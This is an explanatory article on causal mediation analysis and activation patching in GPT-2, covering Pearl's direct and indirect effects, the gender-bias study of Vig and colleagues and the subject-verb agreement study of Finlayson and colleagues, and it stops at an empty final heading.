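# Why a few layers carry much of a language model's behaviour: indirect effects of early-layer neurons and lower-middle-layer attention heads

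## How indirect effects are measured inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way, and much of interpretability research is about finding out which of them matter for a particular behaviour. One method is causal mediation analysis. A researcher changes one word of the text, measures how much the output changes, and then tests the model's internal parts to see how much of that change passes through each. Each part tested is called a *mediator*.

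Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models OpenAI released in 2019. They found that a small share of the model's parts accounted for most of the effect. The strongest neurons were in the lowest layers, and the strongest attention heads were further up. Such findings depend on choices such as which internal value the researcher copies and at which word.

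### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A tokeniser first splits the text into *tokens*, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. "The nurse said that" becomes four tokens. The model then looks up an *embedding* for each token, which is a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in GPT-2 small). After that, it keeps one vector for each token position and updates it at each layer.

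A stack of layers updates these vectors. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and the largest version has 48. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feedforward network). Both blocks add to the running vector and leave what is already there in place, so that information accumulates on the way up. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in one line, leaving out some normalisation steps:

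new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call the running vector the *residual stream*, a term usually credited to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It is the only channel that carries information between parts of the network across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. This makes it feasible to trace the effects of a changed word. When a researcher replaces "nurse" with "man", only the embedding at the second position differs at the start, and every later difference in the network results from it.

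After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position, here "that", into a score for each entry in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Attention heads therefore have to move information about the noun from the second position to the fourth before it can affect the next word. For each position, a head computes *attention weights*, non-negative numbers that add up to 1, for that position and the ones before it. The head uses these weights to average what *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) describes as value-projected representations of those positions, and another matrix maps the result into the residual stream.

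A researcher can copy either a head's weights or its output. For example, a head might put a weight of 0.7 on the noun when the model processes the word "that". Changing "nurse" to "man" might leave this weight unchanged but still change the head's output, because the contents at the noun's position are now different. Copying only the weights from one run to the other would then show no effect for this head, while copying the output might show a large one. Vig and colleagues copied the weights. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer.

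The MLP block works on each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), it multiplies the running vector by a matrix to get a row of hidden units, applies a non-linear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector that it adds back to the stream.

Many authors use "neuron" for these hidden units, but in the mediation studies of 2020 to 2022 it means one coordinate of a layer's output vector at a token position. Vig and colleagues write it as h with three indices, for the layer, the word and the coordinate. With the embedding counted as layer 0, GPT-2 small has 13 × 768 = 9,984 such neurons at the position of "nurse". In their 2024 survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues use the word for any single coordinate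 of the output of a layer or of a block inside it. They concede that this hides how neurons in different places often encode different types of features.

There is also less reason to expect a coordinate of this kind to mean something by itself. The *Primer* argues that an MLP's hidden units are more likely to be independently meaningful because each passes through its own non-linear function. That argument does not apply to the coordinates of a layer's output vector.

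### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

The definitions of direct and indirect effects come from the statistics of cause and effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which may also act on the disease or make the drug work better or worse. The drug can therefore affect recovery directly or through the aspirin, which is called the mediator.

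The *total effect* is the difference in health between treated and untreated patients when everyone takes as much aspirin as they like. To measure the *direct effect*, researchers treat the patients but hold each person's aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. To measure the *indirect effect*, they withhold the drug but give each person the amount of aspirin they would have taken under treatment, so any change in health must come from the aspirin.

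The last of these definitions was Pearl's advance. Holding the mediator fixed isolates the direct effect, but there is no variable one can hold fixed to block the drug's direct effect while keeping its effect through aspirin. Pearl writes that people had therefore regarded the indirect effect as having no operational meaning. He solved this by withholding the drug and changing only the mediator.

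This is hard to do in medicine. Researchers would need to know how much aspirin the same patient takes both with and without the drug, but once a patient has been treated, they can no longer observe that patient untreated. Pearl spends much of the paper on the assumptions under which the effects can still be estimated from data. Vig and colleagues point out that researchers don't have this problem with a language model. They can run the same sentence as often as they like, with any change to the text or the network's internals, and nothing carries over from one run to the next.

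Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, where the response to a change is proportional to its size, but they may not in other systems. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin. The direct effect is zero, because giving the drug while withholding aspirin does nothing. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. The cure comes from the *interaction* between the drug and aspirin. The *total indirect effect*, measured by giving the drug and taking away only the aspirin, includes this interaction.

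### The same effects in GPT-2

In the language-model version the text edit takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin. Recovery becomes some number that one can read off the output. For a prompt such as "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues use the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the pronoun that fits it:

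y = p(he) / p(she)

A value below 1 means the model leans towards the stereotype. For "The doctor said that", the fraction is inverted because the stereotype is "he".

Their worked example goes as follows. After "The nurse said that", the model gives about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", so the odds are 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14. After "The man said that", it gives 31.5% to "he" and 2.4% to "she", and the odds are about 13.1. The total effect is the ratio of the odds after the change to the odds before it, minus 1:

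total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

(The 92.6 comes from the rounded odds. The percentages as printed give a result nearer 93.8.) An effect of 0 means the odds did not change, 1 means they doubled, and −0.5 means they halved. The effect has no upper limit, but it cannot fall below −1.

The total effect measures how strongly the choice of pronoun changes when a word that is gendered by definition replaces one with a stereotyped gender, so calling it an amount of bias could be misleading. The 0.14 reflects the stereotype, but the 13.1 largely reflects ordinary English, in which "he" is the expected pronoun for a man.

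All the effects in the study have this proportional form, whereas Pearl mostly uses a plain difference and mentions the proportional one as an alternative. Vig and colleagues chose the proportional form because the odds vary so much between prompts. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the probability of "he" after "The X said that" runs from 1.1% to 31.8% depending on the profession. Dividing by the starting odds puts the prompts on a common scale, but it also produces very large effects when the starting odds are low. If "nurse" had started at 0.5 and "man" had still ended at 13.1, the total effect would have been about 25. Prompts with the lowest starting odds can therefore dominate an average over many prompts. Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other measures and found broadly the same pattern.

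To write down the remaining effects, let y(A, B) be the odds when the prompt contains the word A and the mediator has the value that it takes when the prompt contains the word B. An ordinary run on the nurse prompt is then y(nurse, nurse), and the definitions become:

total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

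To measure an effect over a whole dataset, researchers compute the ratio for each prompt and average the results. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl in calling the effects "natural" direct and indirect effects, because the mediator is set to a value it would take under one of the two prompts.

Other papers may use a different scale or sign. The general formula in Mueller and colleagues subtracts the output after the intervention from the output before it, and allows the replacement value to be zero or an average over many inputs. An indirect effect of 0.05 in one paper may therefore not be comparable to 0.05 in another.

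### The runs behind one neuron's indirect effect

Measuring the indirect effect of one neuron on the nurse prompt takes three runs of the model. The neuron could be coordinate 300 in layer 4 at the position of the noun.

1. Run "The nurse said that" and note the odds of "he" against "she", which are 0.14.
2. Run "The man said that" and save the value of coordinate 300 in layer 4 at the word "man". The pronoun odds of this run play no part in the indirect effect.
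3. Run "The nurse said that" again. When the computation reaches layer 4, overwrite coordinate 300 at "nurse" with the saved value, and let the model compute everything after that point as usual. Note the new odds.

Suppose the odds in the third run are 0.147 (an invented figure). The indirect effect is then 0.147 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.05, which means that changing the neuron alone raises the odds by 5%. This effect of 0.05 is tiny compared with the 92.6 for the whole change of word. To measure the direct effect, one runs the man prompt while holding the neuron at its value from the nurse prompt.

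Researchers now usually call the copying step *activation patching*. It works only if the two prompts line up token by token. Vig and colleagues kept only professions that GPT-2 stores as a single token, which helps with this. They put 169 of these professions into 17 sentence templates, giving 2,873 prompts. The first two runs can be reused for all neurons, but each neuron needs its own third run. A full sweep of GPT-2 small over all the prompts would take nearly 29 million patched runs, so studies of larger models often test bigger units or use approximations.

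Researchers can also overwrite many neurons together. If they overwrite all the neurons at the noun, in every layer, the indirect effect equals the total effect by definition, because the two prompts differ only at the noun and no other route is left. The total effect is therefore a natural ceiling, and researchers can measure how many neurons it takes to reach it. Copying the attention weights of all heads doesn't guarantee that the two effects will be equal, since the content the heads move still comes from the original prompt.

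### What a probe leaves open

Before studies of this kind, researchers usually looked for something like gender inside a model by training a *probe*. This is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as whether the noun in the sentence is male or female, from the model's internal vectors. If the probe predicts well, the vectors contain that information.

A probe can find information in a layer without showing whether the model uses it. This is the main criticism of probes in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues), the conference version of the same study. A layer's vectors may contain a property by coincidence, or because the property shares a cause with something that the model does use. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021)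 adds that a probe is itself a trained model and may have learned the task on its own, in which case its success is weak evidence about the network being probed.

A neuron could track the noun's gender perfectly even if every later part of the model multiplied that coordinate by nearly zero. A probe on this neuron would score 100%, but patching it would leave the odds at 0.14. Patching, unlike probing, shows which parts carry the effect of the changed word, because it measures the change in the model's output.

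Intervention also has limits. It can show that a neuron affects the pronoun without showing what the neuron represents. It puts the network into a mixed state, mostly "nurse" with a bit of "man", that real sentences may never produce. And a neuron that has no effect when patched alone can still matter in combination with others, as the aspirin did for Pearl's patient. Intervention does provide evidence that the network uses a neuron, for the chosen pair of prompts and output measure.

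### Layer profiles and the two meanings of "concentrated"

Thousands of indirect effects are hard to take in, so researchers summarise them by layer and plot the result against layer number, in a curve called the *layer profile*. For neurons, Vig and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues both average the highest 5% of indirect effects in each layer, which in GPT-2 small means about 38 of 768 neurons.

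Selecting only the highest values raises the curve, because the top 5% of even pure noise would average above zero. Finlayson and colleagues therefore also plotted their curves with all neurons included, and found that the values fell but the shape stayed the same. Both teams also ran models with random weights as a further check. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues instead patched all the heads in a layer together, so each bar shows a joint effect and cannot be compared with an average of individual effects.

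Layer numbers are hard to compare across models of different sizes, because layer 5 is nearly halfway up a model with 12 layers but close to the bottom of one with 48. Dividing the layer number by the number of layers gives the *relative depth*, which is 0.42 in the first model and 0.10 in the second.

A "concentrated" effect may mean one that a few components are enough to reproduce, which is *sparsity*, or one where the components that reproduce it lie in a few layers. Neither property implies the other. The table below uses three invented models, each with six layers of 100 components. The layer columns show how many components in each layer one has to patch, all at the same time, to reproduce the full effect.

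| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Components needed | Few components? | Few layers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 of 600 (5%) | yes | no |
| B | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 of 600 (30%) | no | yes |
| C | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 of 600 (5%) | yes | yes |

Model A is as sparse as model C, but its behaviour can't be traced to particular layers. In model B, two layers are responsible, though nearly every component in them contributes.

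The shape of a layer profile does not distinguish B from C. Assume that the needed components contribute equally, that their effects add up, and that the full effect is the same size in all three models. The top 5% of each layer is its best five components. The curves for B and C are both high in layers 1 and 2 and zero above them, and differ only in height, by a factor of six. The curve for A is flat. The profile is therefore evidence about location. To learn about sparsity, one has to patch growing sets of components together and see how many are needed to reach the effect of patching all of them.

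Vig and colleagues found that about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small were enough to match the full indirect effect. Of those neurons, 57% were in the embedding and the first layer, and the other 43% were spread over the remaining eleven layers.

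## Early-layer neurons in the GPT-2 gender-bias study

Vig and colleagues got the figures of 4% and 57% by replacing a profession with "man" or "woman" in prompts from their Professions dataset and patching neurons at that word.

### The prompts

The professions come from a list that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016. Each has two crowdsourced ratings between −1 and 1, one for how male or female the word is by definition and one for how male or female it is by stereotype. For example, "actress" is female by definition and "nurse" by stereotype.

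Of the 169 words, 130 count as male, 29 as female and 10 as neutral. Several are not jobs ("teenager", "saint", "protagonist"), and some labels are surprising, since "poet", "baker" and "photographer" count as female. Eleven words, such as "nun" and "policeman", have a gender by definition, and Vig and colleagues left these out when they calculated total effects.

Six of the 17 templates end in "that" ("The X whispered that") and the other 11 end in "because" ("The X was promoted because"). To check that the noun's gender affects the pronoun in every template, Vig and colleagues filled each one with "woman" and "man". Depending on the template, "she" was 2.5 to 45.1 times as likely as "he" after "woman", and "he" was 3.0 to 55.4 times as likely as "she" after "man". Changing the rest of the sentence while keeping the same noun can therefore change the odds about 18-fold.

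A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the shorter version of the study, objected that verbs such as "cry" and "drive" may have gender associations. Both runs use the same verb, so it cannot by itself create a difference between them, but it does shift the starting odds and therefore the size of the effects. The reviewer also noted that the model receives only the opening of a sentence. The experiment therefore tests word-level bias, and its results may not hold for more complex sentences, such as "The nurse cried when he started cooking dinner at home."

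The change of word, which Vig and colleagues call *set-gender*, always goes against the stereotype, so "doctor" becomes "woman".

### Total effects, and which professions they come from

Vig and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 and a smaller "distilled" model trained to imitate GPT-2. As a control, they used an untrained copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. The table gives the average total effect in each model, with the columns labelled as in the study.

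| Model | Layers | All | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 6 | 130.86 | 155.31 | 23.47 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 112.28 | 129.36 | 15.16 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 115.95 | 120.60 | 94.75 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 96.86 | 107.44 | 48.99 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 225.22 | 255.22 | 89.31 |

Changing the word raises the odds of the anti-stereotypical pronoun by about 12% in the untrained model, but multiplies them by about 113 on average in the trained GPT-2 small. Vig and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from training. The effect also tends to be larger for words that people rate as more strongly gendered. The ratings correlate moderately with the logarithm of the total effect, at 0.35 to 0.45 depending on the model.

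Vig and colleagues report a total effect in GPT-2 small of 129 for female-stereotyped professions and only 15 for male-stereotyped ones. They suggest that the professions on the female list are more strongly stereotyped.

The labels may be the wrong way round, though. A weighted average of 129.36 and 15.16 is 112.28 only if the larger figure has 85% of the weight, and the corresponding weight in the other trained models is 81% or 82%. Male-stereotyped words make up a similar share of the list, 122 of 148 (82%), when neutral words and those gendered by definition are excluded. The numbers would therefore fit if the labels named the replacement word, so that "female" meant a male-stereotyped profession changed to "woman". This would also make sense for words such as "poet", because GPT-2 may already prefer "he" after "The poet said that", in which case changing "poet" to "man" would have a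 fairly small effect.

Whichever labels are correct, the group with the larger effects accounts for about 98% of the average in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the two groups differ by a factor of only 1.3.

### The profile by layer

In the trained GPT-2 models, the layer profile peaks in the word embeddings (layer 0) and the first layer, then drops quickly and rises slightly again in the middle layers. The random model does not show this later rise.

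Even at the peak, these effects are small. The vertical axis of the plot in Vig and colleagues ends at 0.05, so a typical neuron from the top 5% of the strongest layer changes the odds by at most about 5%. Only many neurons together produce anything like the 113-fold change, and their joint effect is far larger than the sum of their single effects.

Evidence from other models is mixed. Gender-specific neurons cluster in the earliest layers of two open-source language models, according to You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026). But outside the GPT-2 family, Vig and colleagues did not find the same sharp drop in indirect effects after the embeddings.

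Averaging only the top 5% of neurons hides how the effects are distributed within a layer. In GPT-2 small, this average covers 38 neurons per layer and excludes the other 730. Suppose one layer has 38 neurons with an effect of 0.03 each and 730 with none, while another has 300 neurons with an effect of 0.02 each and the rest with none. The first layer is higher on the curve, although its effects add up to 1.14 and the second layer's add up to 6. A layer with one neuron at 1.14 and the rest at zero would have the same average as the first layer. The average also leaves out any neurons with negative effects.

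Averaging over prompts has a similar problem. A neuron that raises the odds by 40% for one profession in twenty and does nothing for the rest has the same average effect as one that raises them by 2% for every profession. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) criticises the study and its successors on these grounds. It proposes studying bias case by case, because components that contribute to one form of gender bias may not contribute to another.

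### How few neurons match the full effect

To find out how many neurons it takes to reproduce the whole effect, Vig and colleagues used a procedure called *top-k* selection, which works as follows for GPT-2 small:

1. Measure the indirect effect of each of the 9,984 neurons on its own, averaged over the prompts.
2. Rank the neurons from the strongest effect to the weakest.
3. Patch the top 96 neurons together and measure their joint effect. Then patch the top 192, the top 288 and so on, until all the neurons are in the set.

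The GPT-2 gender-bias study added neurons to the patched set in groups of 96 to save computation, which took 104 steps instead of 9,984. Patching about 4% of the neurons (roughly 400, or four groups) had the same joint effect as patching all of them.

If 57% of the 400 selected neurons are in the embedding and the first layer, that is about 230 of the 1,536 neurons there, or one in seven. The other 170 or so come from the remaining eleven layers, where only about one neuron in fifty was selected, so the early layers are heavily over-represented.

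Overwriting all 768 coordinates of the embedding at the noun amounts to changing the word itself, so these neurons, 7.7% of the total, reproduce the full effect in any transformer of this kind, whatever its weights. Vig and colleagues found a set about half that size, 4% of the total. This is real sparsity, but much less than the 4% figure suggests on its own.

After the first 4%, most neurons add little and many reduce the effect. For those that reduce it, copying the neuron's value from the "man" run makes the stereotyped pronoun more likely again. A subset of neurons can therefore have a larger effect than the full set. If the neurons at the end of the ranking lower the joint effect, it must have been above 112 before they were added, because the curve ends at 112. The total effect is still a useful reference point for a subset.

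The selected 4% may also not be the smallest set that would work. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, which reused the 17 templates with 299 professions for a total of 5,083 sentences, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) point out that top-k selection assumes each component's importance is independent of the others. Two neurons with large individual effects might be redundant, in which case adding the second would gain little.

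*Greedy* selection avoids this by retesting every remaining candidate after each addition and picking the one that adds the most. Vig and colleagues used it for attention heads, but found that it took too much computation for neurons. It might have produced a smaller set of neurons, possibly with a different share from the early layers.

The uneven data also matter here, because the average of 112 that the neurons have to match comes almost entirely from one of the two stereotype groups. The number of neurons needed for the other group could be quite different. The effects of single neurons are less sensitive to this problem, because a change of a few per cent in the odds stays a few per cent whether the odds start high or low.

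### Replacing the profession with "person"

Vig and colleagues also ran a gender-neutral version of the experiment. They replaced the profession with "person" instead of with "man" or "woman", and measured the probability of "they".

The total effects were much smaller (8.3 in the distilled model, 7.5 in GPT-2 small and 9.6 in GPT-2 medium) and varied less between prompts. After "The X said that", the distilled model gives "they" a probability of only 0.2% to 4.2%, depending on the profession. Vig and colleagues think this is because "they" rarely refers to one person in the models' training data. Some of the probability of "they" may also be for the plural. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", "they" could be the accountant's clients.

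The effects were also distributed differently across layers. In GPT-2 medium, they were spread over all layers and rose slightly towards the later middle ones. In GPT-2 small, the 100 strongest neurons were in the embeddings and the first nine of the twelve layers, with only about 30 in the embeddings and first layer. Vig and colleagues take this as further evidence that the embeddings lack information about gender-neutral reference. In the longer version of the study, they conclude that the models have not learned the concept, at least for these templates.

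However, the effects in GPT-2 small are not quite evenly spread. The embedding and first layer contain 15% of the neurons, so 30 out of 100 is about twice their even share. This figure is also hard to compare with the 57% from the main experiment, because the 57% describes a set of about 400 neurons.

Replacing "nurse" with the gender-neutral "person" does not produce the same concentration of effect in the early layers, which suggests that the early peak depends on which word replaces the profession and which pronoun one measures. If the peak arose simply because a changed word enters the network at the bottom, this replacement should produce it too, since it also changes the embedding in a trained model. The random model cannot rule out that explanation because it has almost no effect to trace. The evidence from the gender-neutral version is limited, though, since the effect is about 15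 times smaller in GPT-2 small and the meaning of "they" is uncertain.

### Coordinates that keep their effect from layer to layer

Vig and colleagues also plotted the indirect effects of the first 100 coordinates in the distilled model as a heatmap, with one row per layer and one column per coordinate. The heatmap has vertical stripes where a coordinate has a similar effect in two or more consecutive layers.

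Such stripes could be due to chance, or to the way each layer adds its output to the running vector. If a layer adds little to coordinate 50, that coordinate keeps roughly the same value in the next layer, and patching it there has roughly the same effect. To separate these explanations, Vig and colleagues counted the stripes between pairs of layers, then shuffled the coordinates and counted again. Shuffling breaks the link between coordinate 50 in one layer and coordinate 50 in the next, so any remaining stripes are coincidences. The real and shuffled counts differed more in the higher layers, so the stripes there are less likely to be random.

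A single value that passes through four layers with little change counts as four neurons, although it may serve only one function. The neuron counts, 9,984 for GPT-2 small and about 400 for the top-k selection, therefore overstate the number of separate pieces of information.

Vig and colleagues interpret the stripes as a sign that the model's representation of the word gradually stabilises. The lower layers still change it a lot, while the higher layers mostly refine it. The researchers suggest this may partly explain the early peak, because neurons in the lower layers have not yet stabilised, vary more and contribute more to the values of other neurons.

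They did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete. A coordinate that keeps its value and its effect through three layers adds the same amount to the curve in each, so settling alone would make the curve level off but not fall. Another possible cause is that the model passes information from the noun to the words after it in the lower layers, so a change at the noun in a higher layer no longer affects them.

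## Why the effect of a changed word moves with depth and position

Patching the noun no longer changes the pronoun once attention heads have copied the noun's gender to later words. This limits how the effect of patching can vary across layers in any transformer, whatever it has learned.

### What the architecture fixes

Suppose a model with L layers processes text from left to right, and two prompts differ in a single word. Let IE(l) be the indirect effect of overwriting the *whole* vector at that word's position after layer l, where layer 0 is the embedding.

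At layer 0, overwriting the whole vector amounts to changing the word itself:

IE(0) = total effect

At the top, the model uses only the vector at the last position to predict the next word. The heads in layer L read the vectors that layer L − 1 produced, and nothing reads what layer L writes at earlier positions. If at least one more word follows the changed word, then

IE(L) = 0

The result is different if the changed word is the last word of the prompt, as in "The nurse" with a verb to follow. In a left-to-right model, the words before it cannot receive any information from it, so their vectors are identical in both runs. The vector at the last position is then the only thing that differs, and overwriting it reproduces the changed run at any depth:

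IE(l) = total effect, for every layer from 0 to L

None of this depends on the model's weights. When other words follow the changed word, training can alter the profile only between its two fixed ends. The profile falls in the layers where heads at later positions attend to the changed word and carry its information forward.

### A four-layer example

Suppose a model with four layers has to continue "The dog often" with a singular or plural verb. Its output is a single score, 0 after "dog" and 1 after "dogs", so the total effect of changing the word, measured as a difference, is 1.0. Heads at "often" copy the subject's grammatical number from the second position. The heads in layer 1 contribute nothing to the final score, those in layer 2 contribute 0.2, those in layer 3 contribute 0.7 and those in layer 4 contribute 0.1.

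If a researcher overwrites the vector at "dog" after layer 2, the heads in layer 2 have already read the old value. Only the heads in layers 3 and 4 read the new one, so the indirect effect is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Overwriting the vector at "often" after layer 2 has the remaining effect of 0.2, because it brings in only what the heads have moved there so far.

The table gives the effects for every layer. It also includes a model whose four layers contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and a prompt that ends with the subject.

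| Vector overwritten | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", if its number leaves mostly in layer 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "often", in the same model | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| "dog", if its number leaves mostly in layer 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog", in the prompt "The dog" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The drop from one column to the next is the part of the effect that the heads in that layer moved away from the changed word. This is only approximate in real models, because effects don't simply add up and other words may hold the information for a few layers. Values in the middle can also exceed the total effect. For example, if the heads in layer 1 contributed −0.2 and the later ones 1.2, patching "dog" after layer 1 would give 1.2.

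### Whole vectors and single neurons

The argument so far is about whole vectors, but the neuron profiles in the GPT-2 studies average the strongest 5% of single coordinates in each layer. The effect at the top is still zero for these coordinates, since none can have an effect if nothing later uses the vector, but the value at the bottom no longer applies.

Two layers with 768 coordinates each can have the same whole-vector effect of 1.0 but distribute it differently. If ten coordinates contribute 0.1 each in one layer and 500 contribute 0.002 each in the other, the average over the top 38 coordinates is 0.026 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second, a 13-fold difference. A single-neuron profile can therefore rise or fall across layers while the whole-vector effect stays the same.

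So the single-neuron profile has to end at zero when a word stands between the changed word and the prediction. When the changed word is the last one before the prediction, the final vector carries the full effect. The model turns that vector into scores with little more than a normalisation and a matrix multiplication, so at least some coordinates must have an effect of their own, and the profile should not end at zero.

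### Subject-verb agreement as a test

Finlayson and colleagues tested this incidentally in an experiment on how GPT-2 makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They used templates to generate 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. The verb directly follows its subject in only some of these structures.

| Structure | Example | Words between subject and verb |
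|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | 0 |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | 0 |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | 1 |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | 3 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | 3 |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | 4 |

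The model receives the prompt up to the verb. A change called *swap-number* switches the verb's subject between singular and plural, so "athlete" becomes "athletes". In the structure "within a relative clause", "lawyers" changes because it is the subject of "like".

The output measure y is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. After the swap the two forms trade places, because the verb that was wrong is now right. The total effect for a prompt then works out as

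total effect = 1 / (y for the singular subject × y for the plural subject) − 1

If the right form is 30 times as likely as the wrong one for both versions of the subject, the total effect is 30 × 30 − 1 = 899. Finlayson and colleagues measured average total effects of 1,000 to 5,000 for the two structures without separation, depending on the size of the model. For a single prompt, this range would mean that the right form is roughly 32 to 71 times as likely as the wrong one. These effects are much larger than those for gender bias, which is unsurprising because training rewards a language model for predicting grammatical text.

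Adverbs between subject and verb raised the total effect further. The researchers suspect this is because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Phrases containing another noun, such as "behind the cars", lowered the total effect.

### Which position the researchers patched

The test depends on which position Finlayson and colleagues patched, which their paper does not state. The evidence suggests it was the subject. They followed the method of Vig and colleagues, who always patched the profession word. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) later reused the method in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, which refers to "the subjects on which we intervene". That paper also counts 9,984 neurons in a 12-layer model, which is the number at a single position.

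The results are further evidence. In the separated structures, the effects fall to zero in the uppermost layers. This could not happen at the position from which the model predicts the verb, because the top layer's vector there determines the output.

### Two layer profiles

Finlayson and colleagues found that the effects of GPT-2's top neurons vary across layers in one of two ways. When the verb directly follows its subject, the effects keep increasing up to the highest layers. When any words separate the subject and verb, even a single adverb, the effects peak at layer 0 and again, more strongly, in the upper-middle layers, then drop sharply and reach zero at the top. The peak is also lower than when the verb directly follows its subject. Including or omitting "that" in the relative clauses makes no visible difference to the pattern.

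Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 may use two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. They note that earlier work found a similar split between short-range and long-range agreement in LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. They also note that earlier probing studies found the most syntactic information in the upper-middle layers, where the effect has its main peak when other words separate the subject and verb.

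The position from which the model predicts the verb offers a simpler explanation for part of the difference. In the adjacent structures, the subject is the last word of the prompt, so its vector still affects the prediction at the top layer. In all the others, the model predicts the verb from a later word, so the effect at the subject has to fall to zero by the top layer, whether the separation is one adverb or a four-word clause. This would explain why Finlayson and colleagues found that the distance between subject and verb mattered less than whether there was any separation. They do not discuss this explanation, which follows from the architecture.

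The position of the prediction does not fully explain the curves. In the adjacent structures, the whole-vector effect is the same at every layer, so the steady rise there must come from how the effect is distributed among the neurons or how the neurons combine. The position also does not explain why the separated structures have their main peak in the upper-middle layers. If attention heads read the subject's number mainly in those layers, that would explain the drop after the peak, but the rise before the peak would need another cause.

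The two shapes also differ from GPT-2's gender profile, which is highest in the bottom layers and rises only slightly in the middle. This difference would fit a model that moves gender information away from the noun earlier than it moves number information away from the subject. But single-neuron profiles cannot establish this, because they can rise while the whole-vector effect stays flat.

### The control with random weights

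Finlayson and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 with random weights. For all structures, the indirect effects peaked at layer 0 and stayed close to zero above it. Even the peak was so small that they doubt it is meaningful. They conclude that the vast majority of the effect in trained models comes from training.

That argument is good for the size of the effects but weaker for their shape, because the trained model's smaller peak in the separated structures is also at layer 0. Dividing each curve by its model's total effect would put the shapes on the same scale, but the random model's total effect is near zero, so its curve could be mostly noise.

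The control is also a reason not to read too much into a falling curve. In the adjacent structures, the effect of the whole vector is the same at every layer in any left-to-right model, even one with random weights, but the single-neuron curve still falls after layer 0. If these tiny values mean anything, single-neuron effects can shrink while the information stays at the position.

### XLNet and its placeholder

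XLNet is a language model that learns to predict the words of a sentence in many different orders. When Finlayson and colleagues tested it, the profiles for all six structures had a similar shape, with effects that approached zero in the final layer. Even the profiles for adjacent structures resembled GPT-2's profiles for separated ones.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that training on so many word orders keeps XLNet from developing separate mechanisms for short and long distances. But XLNet also differs from GPT-2 in where it makes its predictions. It predicts each word from a placeholder that holds the word's location but not its content. This placeholder is separate from the positions of the words already read, so even right after "The athlete" the prediction doesn't come from the vector at "athlete". If they ran the model in this standard way, the effect at the subject had to end at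 zero for every structure.

Both explanations predict a single shape, so the profiles cannot be used to distinguish between them. Data on individual neurons are more informative. The researchers took the top 5% of neurons per layer for each structure and measured how many of these neurons each pair of structures shared. They reasoned that a unified mechanism should produce a high and even overlap across all structures. In XLNet, the overlap was lower than in the other models and was still higher for similar structures than for dissimilar ones. This fits poorly with a unified mechanism but is consistent with an explanation based on position, which allows different neurons to produce profiles of the same shape.

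Position may also explain why the overlap fell to nearly zero in the highest layer of GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, after generally increasing up to the upper-middle layers. In the separated structures, all neurons at the subject have an effect of zero in the highest layer, so the "top 5%" are chosen arbitrarily from tied neurons. A low overlap there is therefore weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms.

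### Models that fill in a blank

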